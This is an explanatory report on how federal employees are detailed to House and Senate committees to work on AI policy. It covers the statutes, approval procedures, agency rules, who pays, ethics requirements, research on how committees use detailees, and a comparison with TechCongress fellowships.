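# Executive-branch detailees to congressional committees as a route into AI policy

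## What is a detail to a congressional committee, and how is one arranged?

A detail is a temporary assignment of a federal employee to duties outside their regular job, to which they later return. Agencies use details to cover absences, try people out in new roles, and lend staff to one another or to Congress. An employee lent to Congress (a detailee) works alongside the regular staff of a House or Senate committee, typically for about a year, but remains an employee of the lending agency (the home agency).

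Committees do most of Congress's detailed work. Their staff draft bills, prepare hearings, question agencies about how they run their programmes and sort through what interest groups send them. To do this work on AI, committees need people who know how engineers test a model, or how a standards body reaches agreement. Some of those people work in the executive branch, at places such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or the Defense Department. A detail is one way for a committee to bring in such a person, and for a technologist already in government to work on AI policy in Congress.

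Committees also borrow staff because they are short of people. *Don't Sweat the Details!* (Mills and Selin 2017) reports that House committee staff fell from 2,233 in 1992 to 1,262 in 2014, with a milder decline in the Senate. Senior staff with the most policy knowledge were the most likely to leave, often for lobbying firms. A detailee provides extra help at little or no cost to the committee. The *Committees' Congressional Handbook*, the Committee on House Administration's rulebook for House committees' staffing and spending, does not require a committee to repay the home agency. Detailees are not House employees, so they don't count toward the Speaker's limit on how many employees each committee may have. The home agency loses a worker for the year, but the employee learns how Congress legislates and gives the agency a contact on the committee.

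Details and fellowships can look alike, but the House rules treat them differently. A fellow comes to a congressional office through an established mid-career education programme and is still paid by a sponsoring employer. The sponsor may be a federal agency or an outside organisation, such as TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress. The handbook has an approval procedure and a numerical cap for detailees, but neither for fellows.

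### The legal basis

A congressional committee may not appoint to its staff anyone "detailed or assigned from any department or agency of the Government" without written permission. Senate committees need it from the Committee on Rules and Administration (the Senate Rules Committee), and House committees need it from the Committee on House Administration, listed in the statute under its 1990s name, the Committee on House Oversight. Congress included this rule in the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946, which gave committees permanent professional staffs, and it is now at 2 U.S.C. 4301(f).

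Read literally, this provision is a prohibition with an exception. The Committee on House Administration treats the exception as the working rule, allowing a committee to "acquire on loan" experts or other personnel if it first gets written authorisation. The provision covers only the borrowing committee. Whether an agency may keep paying someone who now works for Congress depends on the purpose rule, which requires agencies to spend appropriated money only on the purposes for which Congress provided it.

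The same two pieces of law explain why committees can borrow agency staff when members' personal offices generally cannot. The 1946 provision covers committees but doesn't mention personal offices, which leaves personal offices without a statute to get past the separation of budgets between the branches. The Department of Commerce's *Details* (1971), an order that governed that department's loans of staff for more than fifty years, explains the problem. Congress appropriates money for the legislative and executive branches separately, and officials took this as a general bar on using one branch's money for the other's expenses unless Congress had specifically shown that it meant to allow it. The order applied that caution to committees and members' offices alike, but only committees have a provision that contemplates detailees. The bar on personal offices is therefore an inference from these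 laws, not an explicit ban, and agency employees do work in personal offices as fellows.

### The House procedure

A detail to a House committee needs a short paper trail, which the Committee on House Administration sets out in its handbook:

1. The committee's chair writes to the head of the agency. The letter has to explain why the committee needs the person, estimate how long the assignment will last and give the terms of reimbursement, if there are any.
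2. The agency agrees in writing.
3. The chair writes to the Committee on House Administration to request approval, enclosing the letter to the agency, the agency's reply and the candidate's résumé.
4. The Committee on House Administration gives written authorisation. The committee may not take the person on before then.

In practice, the chair's letter to the agency contains more than this minimum. According to Mills and Selin, it is sent after the committee and the agency have already agreed on the detail, and it specifies the individual, the salary, who will pay for travel and roughly what the detailee will do. The final approval is close to a formality. Several committee staff directors they interviewed, including the one at the Senate Rules Committee, could not remember either chamber's supervising committee ever turning a request down. Those interviews are about a decade old, but they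 suggest that the home agency's consent is a much bigger obstacle for an applicant than Congress's.

A House detailing agreement may run for 12 months or until the end of the Congress, whichever comes first. Because a Congress lasts two years, a detail can run the full 12 months if it starts in the spring of an odd-numbered year, but only a few months if it starts in the autumn of an even-numbered year. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so every current detail to a House committee must end by then. A committee that wants to keep its detailee into the 120th Congress will need a new agreement, and a new chair may have to sign the letter after the election.

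The other limit is that a committee's detailees may number no more than 10% of its permanent staff ceiling. The Committee on House Administration rounds fractions down, so a committee with a ceiling of 68 employees may have six detailees at once and would need a ceiling of 70 to get a seventh. The cap applies to the committee as a whole, so the majority and the minority share the six places, and an AI specialist competes for one with experts on the committee's other subjects, such as spectrum or pipelines.

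Each House committee must file a monthly report listing its detailees and the start and end dates of each detail, and the Committee on House Administration posts these reports on its website. Someone considering a detail can easily use the lists to find out which committees take detailees.

### The Senate procedure

The Senate repeats the 1946 provision in its standing rules. Paragraph 4 of Rule XXVII, as published by the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration, bars committees from appointing detailed personnel without that committee's written permission. The paragraph doesn't cap the number of detailees, and Mills and Selin confirm that the Senate has no such cap. A Senate committee can therefore have more detailees than a House committee with the same number of employees. One Senate staff director told Mills and Selin that the committee's investigations unit alone had four. The paragraph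 also sets no time limit, though Mills and Selin describe 12 months as the typical length of a detail in both chambers.

### How a committee chooses a person

Committees usually seek a detailee when a bill or an investigation needs knowledge that nobody on the staff has. Mills and Selin found three ways committees then choose someone. Their 15 interviews, twelve with House and Senate staff directors and three with detailees, are good evidence of how the process works but cannot give exact proportions.

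A committee can write to an agency's legislative affairs office and ask for a slate of candidates, then interview them and choose the best fit. A House staff director called this the "crapshoot" method because the quality of the candidates varied so much.

Occasionally an agency offers a detailee the committee has not asked for. Senate staff directors gave two motives for this. The agency may want a better relationship with Congress or think that a committee does not understand its work. It may also want a promising employee to see how policy gets through Congress. The committee still interviews the candidate and can decline.

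Most often, though, the committee asks for a particular person by name. Committee staff regularly deal with the same programme officials on bills and oversight, and they learn who is competent and who answers questions quickly. Asking for someone they already know is much less risky than choosing from a slate. An AI specialist at an agency is therefore most likely to get a detail by having been useful to committee staff beforehand, for instance by briefing them or helping with the technical language of a draft bill. A specialist whom no committee has met has to rely on a slate or on a supervisor willing to put their name forward.

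When a committee asks for someone by name, the agency often wants to keep that person too. One Senate staff director reported that agencies almost always refused such requests at first, and that the director then had to talk to the head of the department. The director would point out that the committee's detailees could be doing other things or could be investigating that department, and had never failed to get the person in the end. This is only one director's account, and that director had an investigations unit to bargain with. A committee with less leverage may well have to accept the refusal.

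Minority staff use the same channels, but the chair, who belongs to the majority party, signs the requests for both sides. A chair could therefore refuse the minority's requests, but chairs rarely if ever do. A committee staffer who had served in both the majority and the minority over 13 years said this is because majorities change, and nobody wants to be refused after losing one. The staffer added that everyone on the committee had felt the shortage of staff and sympathised.

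### What the home agency allows

Congress's rules leave open who is eligible. Each agency decides that for itself, and the answers differ a great deal.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's property and purchasing, has published its conditions in full. *Detail of Employees* (2025), a GSA order in force until November 2028, limits nominations to full-time employees in the Washington area at grade GS-14 or above. GS-14 is the second-highest of the 15 grades on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, so the rule excludes most people early in their careers, even if they know machine learning well. GSA's congressional affairs office can waive these conditions in special circumstances to meet the needs of the congressional office. Requests to extend a detail beyond 240 calendar days go to the director of GSA's hiring centre, so a committee that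 wants someone for a full year should expect that extra step.

Outsiders can no longer look up the conditions for a detail to a congressional committee at the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department. A 1971 department order required staff to refer any committee request to the Director of Personnel at once and "without encouragement of any kind", and the personnel office had to approve every detail in advance. The Department of Commerce (2025) revoked the order as out of date on April 14, 2025, and pointed employees to an internal human resources bulletin, which the department could revise more easily. The department's *Updates*, a running list of new and cancelled orders, had no replacement as of October 2026. The general rule in the department's *Delegation of Authority for Human Resources Management* (2022) is still public. It classes a detail as a personnel action that an authorised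 appointing officer must approve, and it contains no grade or location requirement for details to Congress. A NIST scientist would have to ask the institute's human resources office what the bulletin requires.

The Defense Department does not allow ordinary details to Congress. Instruction 1000.17, which covers lending staff to other bodies, bars details of civilians or service members to the legislative branch except under the rules for fellowships or those for federal internship and trainee programmes (Department of Defense, 2013). Senior officials can waive parts of the instruction where the law permits, but the normal route is the department's own legislative fellowship, under Instruction 1322.06 of October 2016.

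That fellowship instruction is still in force. The department, which now uses the name Department of War, still listed the 2016 version, with no amendments, in its official *DoW Instructions* in September 2026. A summary of the fellowship that the department updated on August 5, 2026 also cites the instruction as the governing document.

A legislative fellow's path differs from a detailee's in almost every respect. The department's legislative affairs office decides where fellows go, so a congressional office applies for a fellow rather than requesting a person by name. The office can state a preference for a military service or specialty, but the match isn't guaranteed, and offices have historically submitted more applications than there were fellows. Invitations go out in August, replies are due in September, and fellows start in January for at most one calendar year. An office that did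 not apply in September 2026 has probably missed the 2027 group.

Fellows go to the offices of House and Senate leaders and of members who sit on certain committees, including Armed Services, Intelligence, Foreign Affairs and Homeland Security. As a fellow, a Defense Department technologist can work in a member's personal office, which a detailee generally cannot do, but does not normally join a committee's staff. The list of committees leaves out House Science and Senate Commerce, which oversee NIST and handle much of civilian AI policy. A fellow could still work on those subjects for a member who also sits on one of the listed committees.

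The commitment can also last beyond the year in Congress. The Department of the Air Force follows the fellowship with a 24-month tour in a job directly related to legislative work, so an officer who takes a one-year placement commits to about three years away from technical work.

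## Who pays a detailee, whom does the detailee answer to, and what counts as a conflict of interest?

House rules let a committee borrow an agency employee without repaying the agency, but the purpose rule limits when the agency may agree. Congress funds NIST to do its own work, for example, so NIST can't simply use its salary budget to give a committee extra staff.

### When the home agency may pay

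The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), set the current test in 1985. A federal employees' union had complained about the Department of Health and Human Services, which had lent out 78 staff from its anti-poverty office, 15 of them to other agencies. The anti-poverty office paid the full cost of these assignments, $1.776 million, from its own budget.

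For decades GAO let agencies lend employees to each other without charge when the loan added no expense, reasoning that agencies are all parts of one government. GAO abandoned that reasoning in *Questions Concerning the Detailing of HHS Employees* (1985). It held that an agency breaks the purpose rule when it pays its employee to do unrelated work elsewhere, and that the borrower ends up with more money than Congress appropriated to it. GAO let HHS's existing loans stand and applied the new rule only to later ones.

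There are two exceptions. An agency may pay if the work is similar or related to its ordinary work and will help it do something Congress funds it to do. It may also pay if the cost is negligible, as when it briefly lends very few people to a borrower that has no other practical way to get the help.

The first exception is stricter than it sounds. GAO took it from two 1942 decisions about lending employees to congressional investigating committees. Those decisions required that the committee's work actually aid the agency, for instance by saving it from doing the same work itself. A shared interest in the subject was not enough, nor was the chance that the committee would find something useful to the agency. The decisions also required that the agency could spare the employee without harming its own work or hiring someone else. An agency therefore probably can't lend someone for free just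 to gain an ally on the committee or to give a promising employee experience in Congress.

In practice, GAO has accepted a fairly indirect benefit. The Treasury Department lent two employees to the House Committee on Government Operations to help oversee FTS-2000, a new telecommunications system for the government. Treasury wasn't in charge of buying the system, but it was one of the largest users of the existing network and had a seat on the council overseeing the purchase. It expected to put a lot of staff time into the council, and the detailees' work might reduce that time. The Comptroller General accepted this benefit as sufficient in GAO's *Details to Congressional Committees* (1988). GAO relied on Treasury's own account of the benefit, so an agency that wants to lend staff has some room to argue that it would benefit.

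The Justice Department took a stricter position five months later. In *Detail of Law Enforcement Agents to Congressional Committees* (1988), its Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that agents of the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) could be detailed to a committee if the committee paid. It said unreimbursed details to Congress raised such serious legal questions that officials generally should not authorise them.

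The Office of Legal Counsel agreed with GAO about what the purpose rule means and quoted its 1985 test with approval, but doubted that a law enforcement agency could reasonably call work for a committee part of its mission. That doubt applies less to a standards scientist than to an FBI agent. But the executive branch has historically not treated GAO's opinions as binding where they conflict with the Justice Department's, so a cautious agency lawyer can cite the 1988 opinion and ask the committee to pay.

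### An example from NIST

Suppose a committee is drafting a bill that would have NIST write tests for AI models and wants to borrow a NIST specialist in AI measurement. Even without a detailee, NIST's staff would have to work out which tests are feasible and answer the committee's technical questions. The detailee can do some of that from inside the committee. This is close to the Treasury case, so NIST could probably pay the detailee's salary. Its agreement with the committee should name the work the detail will save NIST.

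Suppose the committee is short of staff and puts the same specialist on a bill about airline refunds. That work serves no purpose that Congress funds NIST to pursue, so the committee would have to repay NIST unless the cost was negligible. NIST would also lose its grounds for paying partway through a detail if the AI bill stalled and the committee moved the specialist to airline refunds.

Lawyers at the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, once interpreted "negligible cost" generously. Their guidance, *Non-Reimbursable Detail Agreements*, which was online in 2008, presumed that unreimbursed details are unlawful. But it allowed details under the negligible-cost exception to last up to a year if officials authorised them in stretches of no more than 120 days.

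At current pay, the cost of a year of a senior specialist's time hardly seems negligible. Basic pay at the bottom of GS-15, the top grade, is $126,384 in 2026, according to the House Committee on Ethics' *The 2026 Outside Earned Income Limit and Salaries Triggering the Financial Disclosure* (2026). Even 120 days at that rate costs more than $41,000, before adding the locality supplement for Washington and the government's contribution to benefits. For a full-year detail, then, NIST should rely on the first exception or ask to be reimbursed.

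### Who supervises the detailee

Committee staff direct a detailee's daily work, while the home agency remains the employer. According to the Committee on House Administration, a detailee to a House committee travels under the agency's authority, and the detail agreement determines whether the committee repays the agency for the trip. House funds can't cover other costs the detailee incurs while working for the committee, but the agency can reimburse the detailee, or the chair can pay out of personal funds.

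Appraisal and leave depend mostly on the detail agreement. GSA, for example, expects its agreements to cover supervision and, where applicable, time and attendance and performance management. Detailees at any agency should check these terms before they start. Otherwise, a supervisor at their home agency who saw none of the year's work may write their appraisal. The agreement should specify who approves leave, who writes the appraisal, and how that person will get the committee's view of the work.

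Having legislative staff supervise an executive-branch employee also raises a constitutional question, because the Constitution gives executive power to the President, who must be able to supervise the people who exercise it. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that a detail does not violate this principle as long as the detailee does advisory work and does not act as an "officer" of the United States, meaning someone who exercises significant authority under federal law. An FBI agent could therefore teach a Senate subcommittee about organised crime and how agents investigate it, but could not investigate crimes for federal prosecutors while under the committee's supervision.

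Almost everything a technologist would do for a committee is advisory in this sense. Explaining how a test works, suggesting bill language and preparing questions for a witness all help Congress do its own job. But a detailee should not keep making official decisions for the agency during the detail.

Even when a detail met this condition, the office advised the Justice Department to agree to it only for "particularly compelling policy reasons", and after checking exactly what the detailee would do. That advice was for Justice's own staff, and other agencies can be more willing to lend theirs.

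### Financial interests and political activity

Executive-branch employees detailed to Congress for 30 calendar days or less remain subject to the executive branch's ordinary standards of conduct. On longer details, they instead follow the ethical standards of the branch or body they have joined, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Applicability to employees on detail* (2024). The conflict-of-interest prohibitions in title 18 of the U.S. Code, the federal criminal code, still apply to them under the full text of the regulation on FindLaw. Section 208 of that title, for example, makes it a crime for executive-branch employees to take part in particular matters that affect their own finances. Some agencies also have statutes that limit what their employees may own or do, and the agency rules that implement those statutes still apply during the detail.

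Under Senate Rule XLI, the Senate Rules Committee can approve a detail only after the detailee agrees in writing to follow the Senate Code of Official Conduct as a Senate employee would. The detailee signs Form 41.3, the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Agreement to Comply with the Senate Code of Official Conduct*, which also records the supervising senator, the committee and the detailee's government pay.

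The rule on investments may be the most expensive part of the code for an AI specialist. Committee staff must sell any substantial holdings that their committee's actions may directly affect, according to the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *U.S. Senate Code of Official Conduct Training* (2026). Someone with a lot of stock in an AI developer or a chipmaker should ask about this rule before agreeing to work on an AI bill. The code also bars staff from betting on prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket. A staff member considering a job offer from an AI company must tell the supervising senator and stay out of work involving the company where necessary.

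The House's rules are less clear. The House Committee on Ethics' *House Ethics Manual* (2022) says that detailees are not House employees except in limited circumstances, and that they should ask their home agency's ethics official about gifts to them personally. The committee recommends but does not require that House offices hold detailees to House rules.

After 30 days the executive branch defers to the host's standards, but the House refers detailees to their agency for advice on gifts. If an AI company offers to pay for a House detailee's conference trip, it may therefore be unclear whose gift rule applies. The detailee should get a written answer from the agency's ethics official and follow the stricter rule where the two differ.

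Financial disclosure rules also differ between the chambers. Detailees to the Senate must file public reports if their pay reaches a threshold, generally even if they already file elsewhere, according to a 2021 guide from the Senate Select Committee on Ethics. The threshold in 2026 is $151,661, or 120% of the lowest GS-15 basic pay. Reports are due within 30 days of starting, every May 15 and within 30 days of leaving. Unlike Senate employees above the threshold, detailees don't have to file additional reports on individual stock trades.

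The lowest GS-15 basic pay is about $25,000 below the threshold, but Rule XLI refers to the "compensation" a detailee receives from the government, and locality pay might bring that total above the threshold. Anyone in that position should ask the Senate Select Committee on Ethics whether locality pay counts. The threshold changes with federal pay, so a detailee starting in 2027 should also check the new figure.

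The House Committee on Ethics uses the same threshold, but its memo applies to House officers and employees. A detailee generally isn't either, so any duty to file during a House detail probably comes from the person's agency position. The agency's ethics official can confirm that.

Detailees also face limits on political activity. The Senate generally forbids its employees to solicit or handle money for federal campaigns, and a detailee who signs Form 41.3 accepts the same limit. A senator may exempt up to three designated people in the senator's personal office, but this exemption doesn't cover a detailee on a committee. *Senate Ethics and Campaign Activity* (2025), from the Senate Select Committee on Ethics, covers contributions to an employing senator, which are a separate issue under criminal law. Detailees to either chamber should assume that the Hatch Act, which restricts partisan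 activity by executive-branch employees, still applies to them, because they remain agency employees.

### Divided loyalty and confidential information

A detailee can follow all of these rules and still favour the home agency. In LegBranch's *The Downsides of Using Executive Agency Detailees* (2017), Casey Burgat argues that people who have spent their careers at an agency may take its side without noticing, and that some arrive thinking Congress is meddling in work it doesn't understand. He adds that others have a fixed view on policy and use the detail to promote it. On an AI bill, a NIST specialist might prefer voluntary standards, which NIST helps develop, over binding rules that another agency would enforce.

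The detailee's career gives them another reason to side with the agency. In a 1977 opinion on lending its attorneys to committees, the Justice Department reasoned that a lawyer who expected to return would tend to advance the department's positions. The same could be true of a scientist whose next promotion depends on the agency.

In 1988 the Office of Legal Counsel was more worried about harm to the executive branch. It doubted that a DEA agent could help a committee evaluate the DEA's own programmes and still defend the executive branch's interests. It also pointed out that an agent may know about open investigations, national security matters and internal deliberations, and might share some of this improperly or by accident while supervised daily by legislative staff. A NIST specialist is less likely to know about criminal cases, but could know about unpublished guidance or test results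 that a company provided in confidence.

Both arguments are plausible and give committees and agencies reason to be careful. But neither Burgat nor the Office of Legal Counsel gives an example of a detailee who leaked information or skewed a bill, so it's unclear how often either happens. Committees already have some protection. They usually ask for people they have worked with before, so they often have some idea of a detailee's views, and they know which agency the person will go back to. The detailee advises, but members of Congress decide what goes into the bill.

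The Office of Legal Counsel recommended that the agency ask the committee for a specific description of the work and check it for conflicts. It also recommended reminding the employee, before the detail begins, that the committee has no automatic right to the agency's information, files or documents. The office advised against details in which the committee's work might overlap or interfere with the Justice Department's investigations.

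A committee can take a similar precaution by keeping detailees off oversight of their home agency. The NIST specialist could work on the testing provisions of the AI bill, but other staff would prepare a hearing on how well NIST had spent its budget. The drawback is that the specialist may know more about NIST's failings than anyone else on the staff.

The purpose rule makes it harder to avoid the conflict altogether. The closer a committee's work is to the agency's own, the easier it is for the agency to justify paying the detailee, but the more the agency has at stake in the detailee's advice. The conflict was relatively small for the Treasury employees, who were helping to oversee a purchase that Treasury cared about but did not run. The NIST specialist would be helping to write a law that NIST would have to carry out. If the committee repaid NIST, that would settle the purpose-rule question,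 but the specialist would still be advising on their own employer's powers. The committee should therefore get a second opinion, from its permanent staff or outside experts, on any provision that would give NIST more authority or money.

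## What do detailees do for committees, and how much do they add to Congress's AI expertise?

Most detailees do the same work as a committee's permanent staff, but they have firsthand knowledge of their subject or agency. The best evidence on this comes from Mills and Selin, who combined 15 interviews with a count of detailees from 1997 to 2015. Nobody appears to have done a similar study of detailees working on AI, and there is very little public information about them.

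### The work itself

A Senate staff director told Mills and Selin that detailees write memos on upcoming bills, help draft legislation and negotiate over it after it is introduced. One detailee led the effort to get the wording of certain provisions right and usually handled the technical questions. On an AI bill, that might mean checking whether a definition of "frontier model" covers the systems members have in mind, or whether a test the bill would require exists.

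Detailees can also answer questions faster than their agencies. A committee can always ask an agency for technical help with a bill, but the agency has to coordinate its answer with the administration, which takes time. A detailee can answer on the spot, though the answer may be less polished and may not be the best the agency could give. One staff director called this "triage technical assistance". It is fine for deciding whether a late amendment makes technical sense, but a committee would still want the agency's considered answer on a provision that would govern AI testing for years.

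The staff directors disagreed about when detailees are most useful. Some wanted them for markups, the meetings where a committee amends a bill, and less for long efforts such as renewing an agency's programmes. Another said the committee would have been less likely to let its detailee go during such a renewal. One committee was unlikely to put detailees on pending bills because it feared they would leak information to the executive branch. Others took detailees regardless of the agenda, because they were free and knew things the staff did not. A former detailee recalled that much of the work was last-minute and involved learning an issue, writing the policy and seeing it pass. An AI specialist can therefore expect some assignments outside AI.

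In oversight, detailees research issues and write memos that prepare members for hearings. They also know whom to call. One detailee, for example, told the committee who at an agency was working on a rule, when the final version might come out, and how many public comments had arrived. Many staff directors tried to keep detailees away from oversight of their own agencies, so committees get this inside knowledge mostly through background advice.

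Detailees also help committees deal with interest groups. A NASA detailee regularly met with space companies and, before the chair met with one, wrote a memo on what the company did and what it wanted. A detailee who had tested AI models could do the same before a meeting with an AI developer, and could point out which of the developer's safety claims the committee should question. Technologists may add the most here, because the companies know far more about their systems than most committee staff do.

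Besides looking for expertise, many of the staff directors wanted to know a candidate's party leanings in advance, and preferred someone neutral or sympathetic to their side. One, who worked for a Republican majority, said a liberal Democrat wouldn't fit in because the job would involve things the person might not want to do.

### How many detailees committees have

Mills and Selin counted the detailees listed in every edition of the *Congressional Yellow Book*, a staff directory, from 1997 to 2015. They found that committees averaged between one and two detailees each year, and that the Senate average was always higher than that of the House, where the 10% cap applies. The number of detailees grew by more than 300% over about two decades, while committee staff shrank.

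A few committees use detailees routinely, but most rarely have any. In 75% of committee-years (one committee in one year), the committee had no detailee. If the overall average includes those committee-years, the remaining quarter averaged roughly four to eight detailees each. The highest figure was 25, at the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs in 2014.

Mills and Selin then tested whether detailees went to the committees with the most work. They modelled the two chambers separately and mainly compared each committee with itself in other years. The table gives the predicted change in a committee's number of detailees when each measure goes from its lowest value to its highest. Where the table has no number, they reported only the direction of the change.

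| Measure | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's bills considered on the floor | About 4 fewer | No clear link |
| Hearings held | 2.5 fewer | A little under 1 fewer |
| Major regulations from agencies the committee oversees | No clear link | Over 2 more |
| Average campaign contributions per committee member | A little under 2 more | About 1 more |
| Number of subcommittees | Fewer | More |
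| Laws whose funding authorisation was expiring | No clear link | No clear link |

Several of these results contradict what the interviews led Mills and Selin to expect. They thought committees with more bills and hearings would have more detailees, but House committees with more of either had fewer. They explain the result for bills by saying that some House committees worry about leaks and that party leaders' offices now do much of the House's policy analysis. For hearings, they suggest that a committee with a detailee has less need for a hearing to find out what an agency is doing, or that it gets its information in private meetings instead.

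The Senate result on regulations fits the interviews better. Senate committees had more detailees when the agencies they oversee issued more major rules, such as those with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. An AI specialist who understands how an agency writes rules may therefore be more useful to a Senate committee than one who knows only the technology.

Campaign contributions were the only measure with a clear positive link to committees' use of detailees in both chambers. Mills and Selin used contributions as a proxy for how active interest groups were around a committee, and concluded that detailees may be most valuable for meeting those groups. The interviews make this plausible, but the contributions data can't establish it, and nobody counted the meetings detailees attended. A committee that takes up a big new issue could attract donors and need experts at the same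 time, even if the experts never meet the donors.

The sizes in the table also need some caution because they compare the extremes of each measure, and an ordinary committee's workload changes much less from one year to the next. The study measured how many detailees committees had, not whether the committees' bills got better. Its data end in 2015, before Congress did most of its work on AI. The study gives good reasons to think an AI detailee would be useful, but it doesn't estimate how useful.

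### Detailees who have worked on AI

It is hard to find a single well-documented case of a detailee from NIST, GSA, the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation or an intelligence agency, or of a Defense Department legislative fellow, working on AI for a committee. Some have probably done such work, but committees rarely publish what individual detailees do. Outsiders can't judge what these people contributed without knowing the agency, committee, dates and task.

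The nearest examples come from an invitation list in a 2025 travel filing published by the Clerk of the House. The event was aimed at staff who work on science, technology and innovation. Invitees included a Federal Communications Commission employee on detail to the Senate Commerce Committee and a Federal Trade Commission detailee working as counsel in Senator Amy Klobuchar's office. Both agencies deal with technology companies, but the list gives only titles, so it doesn't show whether either person worked on AI. The second case is unusual because personal offices generally can't take detailees. The detail may formally have been to one of the senator's committees.

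House committees are supposed to report their detailees every month, but as of February 2026 the Committee on House Administration's *119th Congressional Reports* page had only one report, for January 2025, from each of the two main committees for civilian AI policy, the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee. January 2025 is close to the worst month for a count. House details expire when a Congress ends, so every committee had to get new agreements approved at the start of that month. A count from then would be a poor guide to the rest of 2025 or 2026. Someone choosing a committee would probably get a better answer by asking its staff director.

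The House's bipartisan AI task force published its report in December 2024, and one of its leaders thanked the staff for "tremendous" work, according to the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024). The people named in the report include Dahlia Sokolov, policy director at the House Science Committee. She had a key role in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, according to STM's *Dahlia Sokolov*, a biography from a publishers' association. Sokolov joined the committee in 2004 as a fellow of the American Institute of Physics, not from an agency, and became permanent staff a year later. Hers is only one career, but it shows a way of building expertise that a detail doesn't offer by itself, since detailees are supposed to return to their agencies.

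Fellows' work on AI is also much easier to trace than detailees' work. TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows*, for example, names the offices its fellows joined and lists AI among their subjects. This difference in publicity may make detailees look less important to AI policy than they are.

Even with detailees, committees seem to need more people who understand AI. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve the federal government, talked to House and Senate staff in 2025. Its *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026) recommended that each committee that authorises or funds agency programmes have at least one staffer or fellow with hands-on AI skills. A detailee could fill that role for a year, if an agency had someone suitable and agreed to lend them.

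### How the executive branch controls the supply

In September 2003, the federal Office of Personnel Management proposed limiting details to Congress to six months and requiring its director's approval before an agency sent anyone there. Six months would have given a technologist little time to learn how a committee works and then see a bill through it.

The proposal came from a Republican administration, but Mills and Selin report that Republican senators criticized it too. Chuck Grassley worried that Congress would lose the expertise detailees bring. Susan Collins argued that agencies and congressional offices should stay free to negotiate each detailee's assignment themselves. The personnel office never issued a final rule, so agencies continued to decide on these assignments.

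More recent restrictions cover contact with Congress in general. In a memo dated October 15, 2025, the Pentagon's leaders ordered almost all staff to conduct any dealings with Congress through the department's central legislative affairs office. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clamps down on military interactions with Congress* reports that the order covers drafting and technical assistance as well as formal correspondence. The military services and defence agencies had previously managed their own contacts. The memo exempts the inspector general's office, leaves the comptroller's office in charge of relations with the appropriations committees, and preserves whistleblowers' rights.

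A congressional aide told Breaking Defense that staff writing defence bills sometimes need an answer "within minutes", and that clearance could delay it too long. The Pentagon's spokesman replied that the memo concerned internal processes and would not change how Congress gets information. If the aide is right, a Defense Department technologist already working in a congressional office becomes more valuable, because they can answer some questions without asking the Pentagon.

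The memo does not mention detailees or fellowships, and the legislative affairs office already decided where the department's fellows go. But the memo could still affect who becomes known in Congress. Committees mostly borrow people they have already worked with, and an engineer who needs approval for every conversation with committee staff will have fewer chances to impress them. If civilian agencies adopted similar rules, the effect on detailing could be larger, since those agencies can lend staff directly to committees.

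In November 2026 the White House also told all executive agencies to get permission from its counsel and its legislative affairs office before letting any employee testify to Congress. The order came as the administration prepared for investigations by Democrats, who will control both chambers from January 2027 (Caputo, 2026, *White House requires signoff before staffers testify to Congress*). The order does not require White House approval for details, since they are not testimony. But the new Democratic chairs will be asking for staff from agencies that expect the chairs to investigate them.

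Mills and Selin found no statistically clear link between a committee's number of detailees and its ideological distance from the president, which they took as a sign that both branches think the benefits of detailing outweigh partisan differences. But their estimates were imprecise, and both pointed towards fewer detailees when the committee and the president were further apart. The Senate link narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Bargaining may also be harder in 2027, because hinting at an investigation, as one Senate staff director did, works less well when the committee has already promised to investigate.

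### Staff cuts and recalls since 2025

Agencies also have fewer technologists to lend. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts* that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has lost roughly a third of its staff. The Partnership for Public Service notes that nearly every member of the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon technology team, resigned in April 2025. The Pentagon doesn't offer ordinary details to Congress, so those resignations reduce the pool of possible legislative fellows, not detailees. At a House Science subcommittee hearing in January 2026, Democrats asked White House science adviser Michael Kratsios how the job losses would affect the administration's AI plans, according to Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead on how workforce churn will impact* (2026).

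It is less clear how many AI specialists NIST still has. The president's 2026 budget proposed cutting the agency's funding by 43%, but appropriators in both chambers rejected the proposal, according to a letter from Rep. Foushee's office. The proposal is therefore a poor guide to NIST's current AI staffing.

Staff cuts probably reduce details by more than the departures alone would. The specialists who remain have more to do, so their managers have more reason to refuse a detail. Managers may also find it harder to show that the agency can spare the person, as GAO's main exception for free details requires. But a specialist whose programme has shrunk may be keener to spend a year in Congress. No published figures show which effect is larger.

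There appear to be no public reports of an agency recalling a detailee from a congressional committee since January 2025. The closest event was within the executive branch, when the White House sent home about 160 career employees detailed to the National Security Council that month while it reviewed whether they fit the president's agenda, according to Fortune's *Trump staff sends 160 national security aides home as the White House* (2025). The borrowing office removed those detailees, whereas an agency that recalled someone from a committee would be taking staff away from another branch, and the chair could object publicly.

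Refusals would be harder to detect. Agencies were turning down requests for detailees long before 2025, usually in private, and a committee that hopes to get a refusal reversed has little reason to publicise it. The lack of reported refusals is therefore weak evidence that agencies are still lending staff as they used to.

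## How does a detail compare with a TechCongress fellowship?

Only people who already work for the federal government can get a detail, and they are expected to return to their agency afterwards. TechCongress takes people from outside government but doesn't guarantee them a job when the fellowship ends. An engineer at an AI company therefore can't get a detail, and a NIST scientist who chooses a fellowship over a detail usually gives up a higher salary and a job to return to.

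### How TechCongress works

Travis Moore started TechCongress in late 2015 after six years working for a Democratic House member, during which he had struggled to find experts who could answer the technology questions he kept getting. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) reports that he modelled the programme on the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's Health Policy Fellows, which brings medical professionals to Congress for a year. The first class had two fellows. By mid-2026 the total number of fellows was nearly 140 (Khan, *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, 2026).

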